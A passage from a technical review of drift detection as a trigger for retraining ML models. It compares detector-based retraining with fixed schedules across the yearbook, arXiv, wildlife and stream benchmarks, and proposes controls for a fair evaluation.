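| Every five years | about 15 | 92.4% | about 91,000 |
| AutoDrift | 14 | 92.7% | 87,000 |
| MMD above 0.05, short window | 8 | 90.1% | 107,000 |
| MMD, window five times as long | 3 | 88% | 123,000 |

Böther and colleagues conclude that drift triggers can reduce cost. This is clearly true compared with yearly training, since AutoDrift avoided 61 trainings and lost only 0.4 points of accuracy. But most of the saving comes from training less often, which needs no detector. If each training counts as the assumed number of errors, AutoDrift saves the equivalent of 57,000 errors compared with yearly training, and training every five years saves about 53,000.

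The five-year schedule is the fair comparison for testing AutoDrift's timing because it involves almost the same number of trainings. AutoDrift was 0.3 points more accurate, which favours drift alarms. Such evidence is rare because most studies of tabular data don't include a schedule with a similar number of trainings. However, the difference is small and comes from three runs, and a five-year schedule that started a year or two earlier might have produced a different result.

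It is also unclear how much AutoDrift was responding to drift. About 30,000 photos remain after a warm-up period in which Modyn trained at least every three years. Checking every 100 to 500 photos, as Böther and colleagues did with the fixed threshold, would lead to roughly 4 to 19 trainings even if the photos never changed. AutoDrift's total of 14 is within that range, so it may have worked partly as a slightly irregular schedule.

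Retraining responded more clearly to drift with the fixed threshold. According to Böther and colleagues, from 1940 on, the models in the version with eight trainings used data up to 1941, 1954, 1968, 1971, 1975, 1978 and 1988. Four of these seven trainings fell between 1968 and 1978, around when older models began to fail. The detector used no labels or future data, so this is good evidence that MMD on embeddings detected a change that affected model performance.

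Even so, average accuracy was 2.3 points lower than with the five-year schedule, which trained about twice as often. The comparison did not include a schedule of eight evenly spaced retrainings, one every nine or ten years, so it is unknown whether the eight alarms came at better times.

Triggers based on measured accuracy also did well. They started a training when accuracy on 250 photos fell below a threshold between 80% and 95%. Higher thresholds generally led to more trainings and better results, but 80% did better than 85% because it fired slightly later and produced a better model. The premature alarm on the exceptional machine at ING caused a similar problem.

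### Paper titles

The second stream consists of about two million titles from the preprint server arXiv, dated 1990 to 2024. DistilBERT, a compact language model, sorts each title into one of 172 subject categories. Böther and colleagues report top-2 accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if the true category is among the model's two best guesses. The model's performance declines slowly on this stream, with no sudden break like the one in the 1970s.

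The best fixed threshold they describe led to 6 trainings and an accuracy of 70%. Retraining every five years, which would mean about six or seven trainings over the same period, did slightly better. When drift is slow and steady, no moment to retrain is much better than another, so a detector helps little.

AutoDrift reached 73.8% with 30 trainings. That is 3.8 points more than the fixed threshold, but it took five times as many trainings, so the gain may come entirely from training more often. A schedule with as many trainings as AutoDrift would retrain roughly once a year. Böther and colleagues plot several schedules next to AutoDrift but discuss only the one that retrains every five years.

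Accuracy triggers were very sensitive to their threshold on these data. A threshold of 70% led to 12 trainings, while 75% led to 154. The higher threshold was probably more than the model could usually achieve, so its accuracy was below 75% most of the time, even right after training, and the trigger kept firing although more training could not fix this. A trigger based on retraining gain would have stopped firing.

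### Settings and costs

Böther and colleagues argue that setting a retraining schedule requires knowing beforehand how fast the data change, while drift triggers get this information from the data. The results only partly support this, because the trigger's threshold also has to suit the data. The fixed threshold that worked for photos was 0.05, and the one for titles was 0.0005, a hundred times lower. With the photo threshold, the detector would probably never have raised an alarm on the titles. A team can more easily guess that a model needs training every few years than guess the right MMD threshold.

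They also chose the thresholds with hindsight. For the yearbook photos, they tried all 18 combinations of three thresholds, three checking intervals and two window lengths, and measured the results on the same photos. The version with 8 trainings was the best of these. A team with a new stream would have to pick one combination in advance and might do much worse.

AutoDrift is an improvement in this respect, since the same rule gave reasonable results on both datasets. But the user still chooses the checking interval, the number of past scores and the percentile. Together these largely determine how often it triggers retraining on a steady stream, so choosing them is similar to choosing a schedule.

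The savings also depend on the resources each training uses. In these experiments, each training used only the new data, so the models trained on each example equally often under every trigger. Fewer trainings therefore did not reduce the computation on the data. They saved the overhead of starting a job and the checks that a company would run before each release, but the detector added work. If each training used all past data, training computation would fall roughly in proportion to the number of trainings, and a detector could more easily save more computation than it uses. The same would hold for models that take a lot of computation to train. Böther and colleagues leave generative language models to future work.

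### Earlier systems that combined drift detection and retraining

Böther and colleagues wrote that they knew of no paper that had used drift detection to make training decisions for large neural networks with real images or text. Smaller vision systems had already done something close to this, so the claim, taken literally, depends on the word "large". *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) describes a system for trail cameras, which photograph passing wildlife. The system averages a camera's photos from one day into a single image and compares it with the backgrounds in the training data. It retrains automatically after deployment. *EdgeMA* (2023) detects changes in how common each class is in video on small devices, and retrains the model in real time.

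*DriftGAN* (2024) describes ODIN, which detects drift with autoencoders and then switches to a suitable classifier it has already trained instead of retraining. This could work well for recurring changes, such as those between day and night.

By 2026, retraining at fixed intervals and retraining when drift is detected were both familiar in video analysis. *DIALER* (2026) argues that fixed intervals waste scarce computing power when there is little drift, and that drift detection adds complexity and overhead. Modyn adds to this earlier work by comparing several kinds of trigger over decades of real data.

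The closest precedent for text comes from Amazon, where Khaki, Aditya and colleagues (2023, *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data*) studied a classifier trained on about 800,000 labelled sentences to decide whether a sentence is about shopping. They collected about three years of later data, split it by month, and measured the MMD between each month's data and the data used to develop the model. The correlation between MMD and the classifier's AUROC was −0.65, so the model tended to do worse in months with more drift.

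The correlation of −0.65 seems too weak to support Khaki and colleagues' conclusion that their drift score can accurately predict when a model will get worse, since it accounts for only about 43% of the variation in AUROC. The drift also grew over the three years while performance fell, and any two quantities with opposite trends are negatively correlated. The number of months since training, which is the information a retraining schedule uses, might have predicted the decline just as well. A better test would be whether months with unusually high drift *for their date* also had unusually low performance.

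Khaki and colleagues then retrained a different model, which identifies the topic and intent of a user's request. They compared its training data with one month of production data and picked out the samples with the most drift. A larger model labelled these samples using information that isn't available when a request comes in, such as earlier conversations. They added the labelled samples to the training data and retrained the model. The test set contained only requests that the model should reject, and the table shows how many it wrongly accepted.

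| Added training data | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 73.15% |
| More copies of rare training samples | 71.48% |
| New samples of kinds missing from the training data | 61.85% |
| New samples with the most drift | 59.68% |

The model did not reject more valid requests as a result. The drift score clearly helped in choosing what to train on, but the experiment did not test when to train. Most of the improvement seems to come from having new data at all, since selecting new samples by clustering, without a drift score, achieved 11.3 of the 13.5 points. A comparison with a random sample from the same month would have shown how much any selection method adds.

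### The same drift in different models

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), co-written by one of Modyn's developers, uses the same yearbook photos. Holzinger and Colletti trained many kinds of network on all the photos up to a given year and tested them on photos from later years. They did not test retraining triggers, but their results are relevant to how often a model needs retraining.

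The same change in the photos reduced accuracy by very different amounts across models. A medium-sized convolutional network's accuracy fell about 14 points, from 92.8% on the period it had just trained on to 79.0% on later years. Large pretrained image models lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points when Holzinger and Colletti kept them frozen and trained only a final layer. A small, plain network with no built-in knowledge of images lost only 7.1 points, from 69.3% to about 62%.

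Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the features each network learns. They argue that the details that best separate the classes in one period are also the first to go out of date. This is plausible, but the plain network is a weak example. Guessing gives about 50%, so the plain network started only 19 points above guessing and lost 37% of that margin. The convolutional network lost 32% of a much larger margin, so by this measure the plain network was no more stable.

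How steadily a model performed over time also depended on the task. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, was the steadiest model at predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, but on arXiv papers it lost 6.5 points of AUROC over time, about twice as much as most others.

A drift score from a general encoder would be the same for all of these networks, although one may need retraining much sooner than another. Scores on the deployed model's own embeddings differ between models, but they have no fixed relation to lost accuracy. If a team replaces its network, the old drift threshold or retraining schedule may therefore no longer be suitable.

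### Wildlife photos

Two studies of camera-trap photos compare drift alarms with regular retraining. In the first, Regol and colleagues tested their forecasting method, UPF, on photos from many locations. The scores below combine errors and retraining costs over a range of retraining prices, and lower scores are better.

| Rule | Combined cost |
|---|---|
| Best possible schedule, known in hindsight | 2.50 |
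| UPF | 3.05 |
| ADWIN, stricter setting | 3.74 |
| Fixed interval, chosen on past data | 3.75 |
| ADWIN, looser setting | 4.26 |
| KSWIN, either setting | 4.43 |

Retraining on ADWIN alarms did as well as retraining at a fixed interval when ADWIN used the stricter setting, but clearly worse with the looser one. KSWIN did worse still. Its cost was the same at two very different significance levels, which suggests it made the same decision at nearly every step regardless of the setting. No detector had a visible advantage over the fixed interval, though with only three trials, the small differences are not meaningful.

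The second study, *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models* (Rastikerdar et al., 2024), reports a better result for alarms, with an extra step between the alarm and the training. It presents WildFiT, a system for cameras with no internet connection, to address the loss of accuracy over time. At three test locations, accuracy fell by 8.7, 24.1 and 28.5 points between earlier and later photos.

Animals rarely walk past such a camera, but it can photograph the background at any time. WildFiT raises an alarm when the background or the mix of species in the model's predictions changes. It then pastes animals cut from old, labelled photos onto the current background. The species in each of these artificial photos is known, so WildFiT can measure the model's accuracy under the new conditions without waiting for labels. It retrains the model, also on artificial photos, only if that accuracy has fallen.

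Compared with training at regular intervals, WildFiT was up to 1.5% more accurate and needed 50% fewer rounds of training. No alternative in the comparison was more accurate with fewer rounds. The check is also up to 160 times faster than a round of training. However, the gains over regular training come from the alarm and the check together, and the check is probably responsible for much of them, because it filters out harmless drift.

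Fast alarms are hard to use in fraud detection because the new cases have no labels yet. WildFiT also avoids this problem, because it can create labelled examples of the new conditions on the day they appear. This works because a zebra's label stays the same when the background changes to dry grass. The online shop could do the same when its sellers switch to white backgrounds, by pasting shoes and bags from its old photos onto white. It could not do this for slippers, which are missing from those photos. WildFiT would similarly miss a new species or an animal whose winter coat looks different.

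## What a retrained model's accuracy says about a drift detector

Researchers often test a drift detector by retraining a model whenever the detector raises an alarm and checking whether accuracy rises. Most of the comparisons in the last two sections work this way. But the rise can have little to do with the detector, because retraining gives the model newer data, which often improves accuracy regardless of when the retraining happens.

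Suppose drift makes a model less accurate until it is retrained. A detector that ignores the data and fires at random on 5% of batches triggers retraining an average of 20 batches after the drift. Even this detector can make the model much more accurate than one that is never retrained.

### Random alarms and fixed intervals

Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, showed how large this effect can be on one of the field's most popular datasets. The Electricity dataset holds 45,312 half-hourly records from New South Wales, Australia, each labelled "up" or "down" according to whether the electricity price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. The task is to predict this label, which is "down" 58% of the time. If the labels were independent, repeating the last one would be right about 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²),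 but it is right 85% of the time because the price stays up or down for long periods.

Žliobaitė then considered a worthless detector that raises an alarm after each example with a fixed probability. The model ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since the last alarm. With no alarms, it always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. With an alarm after every example, it repeats the last label and is right 85% of the time. Between these extremes, accuracy rises as random alarms become more frequent. Žliobaitė also collected 17 published results on this dataset, and 11 of them were worse than repeating the last label.

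Electricity prices are an extreme case, but some dependence of this kind is hard to avoid. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (Read, 2018) argues that concept drift always implies dependence over time. If the distribution changes, recent examples are usually a better guide to the next one than old examples.

Bifet, one of the two inventors of ADWIN, made the best-known criticism in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017). He compared detectors with a rule that rebuilt the model each time a fixed number of examples had arrived. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) says this rule gave better accuracy than every detector in the study. *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* (Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) says only that it beat some leading detectors on the electricity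 and forest datasets, which several of the retraining studies above also used.

Almeida and colleagues measured the effect of random alarms on six real datasets by resetting a Hoeffding tree with a fixed probability after each example. The tree did best with a reset probability of 1% on the electricity data, 3% on the forest data (about 17,000 resets) and 4% on a set of poker hands. On the other three datasets (weather, flight delays and parking spaces), it did best with no random resets. So random alarms can make a detector look good on some streams, but not on all.

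### *The Window Dilemma*

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) extends the criticism to drift detection itself. Its example is a stream of single numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. A detector that compares the start of this period with its end must choose where to split the window. The table shows roughly what each part looks like for three different splits.

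| | Older part: mean, standard deviation | Newer part: mean, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True start and end | 0, 1 | 10, 1 |
| Cut at step 10 | 0.5, 1.0 | 5.5, 2.8 |
| Cut at step 50 | 2.5, 1.8 | 7.5, 1.8 |
| Cut at step 90 | 4.5, 2.8 | 9.5, 1.0 |

An early cut describes the start well and the end badly, and a late cut does the reverse. A cut in the middle describes both ends with equal accuracy but makes them appear to overlap more than they do. The two means differ by only about 5, half the true difference, wherever the cut is.

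Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the drift a detector finds comes from the windows and not necessarily from the stream. This is true of the size of a drift score, but the drift in the example is real, and they accept that a detector might well raise an alarm at any of these cuts. The choice of cut also matters less for retraining, because the useful comparison is between current data and the model's training data, and the team knows which period the training data cover.

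Their second claim is that people can rarely verify a detected drift, because real data streams seldom come with a record of when they changed. Researchers therefore use the retrained model's accuracy instead. They reason that if a detector works, retraining at its alarms should improve accuracy, so an improvement shows that the detector works. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that this is a fallacy, since retraining might have improved accuracy anyway. They call drift detection "ill-posed" for this reason.

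The logical point seems right, but "ill-posed" is probably too strong. People sometimes know the date and cause of a change, as with COVID-19 in the chest X-rays or the monitoring equipment in the Czech network data. It is also clear what it means to ask whether two given windows differ by more than chance would explain. But a retrained model's accuracy alone can't show that an alarm came at a better time than some other moment.

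### Detectors against simpler methods on 11 streams

Gower-Winter and colleagues also compared detectors with simpler methods on 11 real or partly real streams. They used DDM, ADWIN and two detectors that monitor inputs, D3 (a domain classifier) and IBDD. At each alarm, they restarted a naive Bayes model or a Hoeffding tree from scratch. In a comparison version, they restarted the model at fixed intervals instead, usually every 60 examples.

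They also tested ordinary random forests retrained on a fixed schedule, with no drift detection. One kind trained on only the latest batch of examples and another on all examples so far. A batch was 50 examples on most streams, 500 on the insect data and 5,000 on the forest data. The table shows the accuracy of some of these methods on five streams, and their median rank among all 22 methods across the 11 streams.

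| Method | Electricity | Forest types | Insects (abrupt drift) | Weather | Rialto Bridge | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8% | 91.4% | 25.0% | 68.1% | 0.0% | 22 |
| Hoeffding tree, no restarts | 80.2% | 79.7% | 54.9% | 72.6% | 27.3% | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree, fixed restarts | 86.0% | 87.3% | 40.0% | 72.6% | 53.9% | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree, DDM | 86.1% | 85.3% | 60.5% | 71.4% | 41.5% | 9 |
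| Hoeffding tree, ADWIN | 83.9% | 79.0% | 61.3% | 70.6% | 44.5% | 12 |
| Hoeffding tree, best version of D3 | 86.4% | 85.7% | 59.4% | 72.2% | 55.8% | 9 |
| Random forest, latest batch | 81.9% | 78.1% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 80.3% | 4 |
| Random forest, all past data | 78.2% | 78.7% | 63.2% | 79.1% | 81.3% | 3 |
| Adaptive random forest | 88.3% | 89.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 72.8% | 2 |

Neither detectors nor fixed restarts are clearly better. Fixed restarts beat DDM on nine of the 11 streams with naive Bayes, but on only four with the Hoeffding tree. On the insect data, fixed restarts did much worse than no restarts, probably because 60 examples are too few to learn six classes.

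The choice of model mattered far more. Both scheduled forests ranked well above all the single models that used a detector. Only the adaptive random forest did better. It uses drift detection, replacing a tree when an ADWIN detector inside the forest raises an alarm, but it also learned from every label immediately. When Gower-Winter and colleagues made it wait for batches, as the ordinary forests did, its accuracy on the forest data fell from 89.4% to 69.7%. The ordinary forest trained on all past data then beat it on eight of the 11 streams.

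They ask what a drift detector is for if keeping all the data and retraining regularly works so well. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it compares forests retrained on a schedule with single models retrained at drift alarms, so much of the difference may come from the forests and not from the schedule. A direct test would retrain the same ordinary forest at drift alarms, which they did not try. They also left out the cost of retraining, although they trained the ordinary forests about 900 times on the electricity data.

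### When accuracy and detection disagree

Komorniczak studied how accuracy relates to detection on artificial streams, where the true drift points are known. The detector in these experiments fired at random. The main experiment used 500 streams, each with 500 batches of 200 examples and between 3 and 25 abrupt drifts. A classifier trained on the first batch stayed unchanged until an alarm, when a new one replaced it.

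Higher accuracy was associated with fewer missed drifts, the strongest link in the study. It was also associated with more false alarms and with alarms further from the nearest drift. This makes sense for a frozen model, because a missed drift can leave it wrong for a long time, while a false alarm often just replaces one adequate model with another.

The link also depended on the kind of data. Sine and AGRAWAL, two popular generators of artificial streams, produced drifts that hardly affected accuracy, so accuracy was almost useless for measuring detection on those streams. When drift was gradual, several alarms during one transition could help the model but counted against the detector. Because Komorniczak tied the chance of an alarm to the number of drifts, the study doesn't show what happens when a detector fires far more often than the data change.

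Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, tested seven detectors that monitor only a model's inputs. They ran them on 11 real data streams, with many settings for each detector, and restarted a Hoeffding tree classifier at every alarm. On nine streams, accuracy generally rose with the number of alarms up to a point and then fell, probably because the tree had too few examples to learn from between restarts. On the other two, accuracy kept rising. One of these, a set of outdoor objects, has 40 classes, but its examples are ordered so that repeating the last label is right about 90% of the time, compared with 81% for the best result with a detector.

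IBDD had the highest accuracy on five streams, more than any other detector. Yet it was among the worst at detection on the one stream that had both known drift points and stable periods between them. Lukats and colleagues measured detection there with the *mean time ratio*:

MTR = (mean time between false alarms / mean detection delay) × (1 − missed detection rate)

IBDD's best setting scored 7 and D3's scored 105. But this measure isn't neutral either. D3's top-scoring setting missed three of the five drifts and scored high largely because its false alarms were very rare. A detector called BNDM found all five drifts but scored only 34. Anyone who needs to catch every drift would presumably prefer BNDM.

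Accuracy can also be high when a monitor detects nothing. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) attached a CUSUM monitor to an adaptive random forest. CUSUM adds up excess errors and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. With their stricter threshold of 50 and a tolerance of 0.01, a 33-point jump in the error rate takes about 50 / (0.33 − 0.01) ≈ 156 examples to raise an alarm. The forest recovered before then, and the monitor missed the change in all 100 runs. With a threshold of 25, it missed about 8% of 33-point jumps but 96% of 50-point jumps, because the forest adapts faster to bigger changes.

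These misses hardly matter for retraining, since the model has already recovered, but they would matter a great deal to a fraud investigator who relied on the monitor to detect a new kind of attack.

### Scoring a trigger by what retraining gains

This suggests a reply to the critics, that accuracy is a bad measure of change detection but not of decisions about when to retrain. A team that just wants a better model doesn't need to know whether an alarm matches a real drift. It should judge a detector by the model's accuracy, as long as it also penalizes each retraining. Without that penalty, a detector could score well just by firing often.

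Anderson, Koh and Dobbie, in *Lift-Per-Drift* (2018), proposed a score along these lines:

lift-per-drift = (accuracy with alarms − accuracy without alarms) / number of alarms

The score can be computed without knowing the true drift points, and it is negative if acting on the alarms lowers accuracy. A second version penalizes extra alarms less. It multiplies the rise in accuracy by (1 − r) / (1 − rⁿ), where n is the number of alarms and r is a setting between 0 and 1.

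Suppose three detectors run on the same stream of a million predictions, with $0.10 for each error and $200 for each retraining.

| Alarms | Rise in accuracy | Lift-per-drift | Version with r = 0.5 | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 2.0 | 2.7 | $3,600 |
| 10 | 10 points | 1.0 | 5.0 | $8,000 |
| 100 | 15 points | 0.15 | 7.5 | −$5,000 |

The best row is different in each of the last three columns. Plain lift-per-drift is highest with two alarms because the first few retrainings bring the largest gains. Lukats and colleagues found the same bias towards few alarms in their experiments, and on seven of the 11 streams, settings with higher accuracy tended to have lower lift-per-drift. The version with r = 0.5 gives almost no penalty for extra alarms. A team that can put a price on errors and retraining is better off using the net saving, which the cost-aware methods try to maximize.

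Lift-per-drift also measures the gain over a model that never retrains, not over a matched schedule.

Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks*, score each decision by the F1 that retraining would gain. They used this score to test ALERT, their own detector, which combines KS tests and PSI on the raw inputs and on a small network's embeddings. With g for the gain in F1, the scores are:

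| | Retrain | Keep the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data with drift | g | −g |
| Data without drift | g − 0.1 | 0.1 |

In one test, a model located a Bluetooth transmitter from signal strengths, which differ between winter and spring because new leaves block more of the signal. Ten of 30 new datasets contained drift. ALERT scored 4.28 out of a possible 4.5, and the best of ten standard methods scored 2.0.

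This score usefully penalizes a missed drift more when retraining would have gained more. But it still partly measures detection, because retraining scores better than keeping the model even if it gains only 0.01 when the data have drifted, and must gain more than 0.2 to do so when they have not. A score for the retraining decision alone would assign g minus the cost of retraining to retraining in both rows, and zero to keeping the model.

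The test also didn't include a fixed retraining schedule for comparison. Tziouvaras and colleagues put drift in every third dataset, so a rule that retrained on every third dataset, starting with the second, would have scored the full 4.5 without examining any data.

### What a fair test needs

A test of a detector's timing needs to compare it with a schedule that has the same number of retrainings, as in the flight-delay study. If the alarms led to 12 retrainings in a year, for example, the schedule could have 12 evenly spaced ones. If the numbers differ, the test should at least penalize each retraining, preferably with several penalty sizes.

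Random alarms are a useful second control, although they are easier to beat than a fixed schedule. After a lasting change, the next retraining comes about half a month later on average if the model is retrained on a schedule 12 times a year, but about a month later if retraining happens at random times at the same rate. A detector that beats random alarms but not the schedule therefore provides some information about the stream, but not enough to justify using it to trigger retraining.

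A team can also use random alarms to check whether a detector's result could be luck. It can replay the year with 19 random sets of 12 retrainings and compare the resulting accuracy with that from the detector's 12. A detector that fires at random has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19.

Labels should arrive as late in the test as they do in production. Otherwise, the test may reward a model for repeating labels that a real team would not have yet. The test should include a rule that repeats the latest available label, since a trigger that can't beat this rule is of little use. For each period, the test should use only a model that existed by then, as Modyn's scoring does, and should also allow time for training and release.

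Thresholds and window sizes should be chosen on an earlier part of the stream and then kept fixed. Lukats and colleagues tried up to 72 settings for a single detector and reported the best result on each stream, which is reasonable for a survey of what detectors can do but not for judging a retraining trigger. The methods a detector is compared with should follow the same rule. The random triggers of Almeida and colleagues did not, because their best firing rate was chosen from the test results.

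Finally, the comparison needs more than one stream, because a detector that is no better than a schedule should still win on about half of streams. With 11 independent streams, such a detector would win on at least eight about 11% of the time and on at least nine about 3% of the time. In the tests by Gower-Winter and colleagues, the best version of D3 beat fixed restarts of the Hoeffding tree on eight of 11 streams, which is encouraging but could be luck. Ideally, the tests would also include streams in which drift does no harm. Dasari had good reasons to screen these out, but a detector can waste the most retraining on them.
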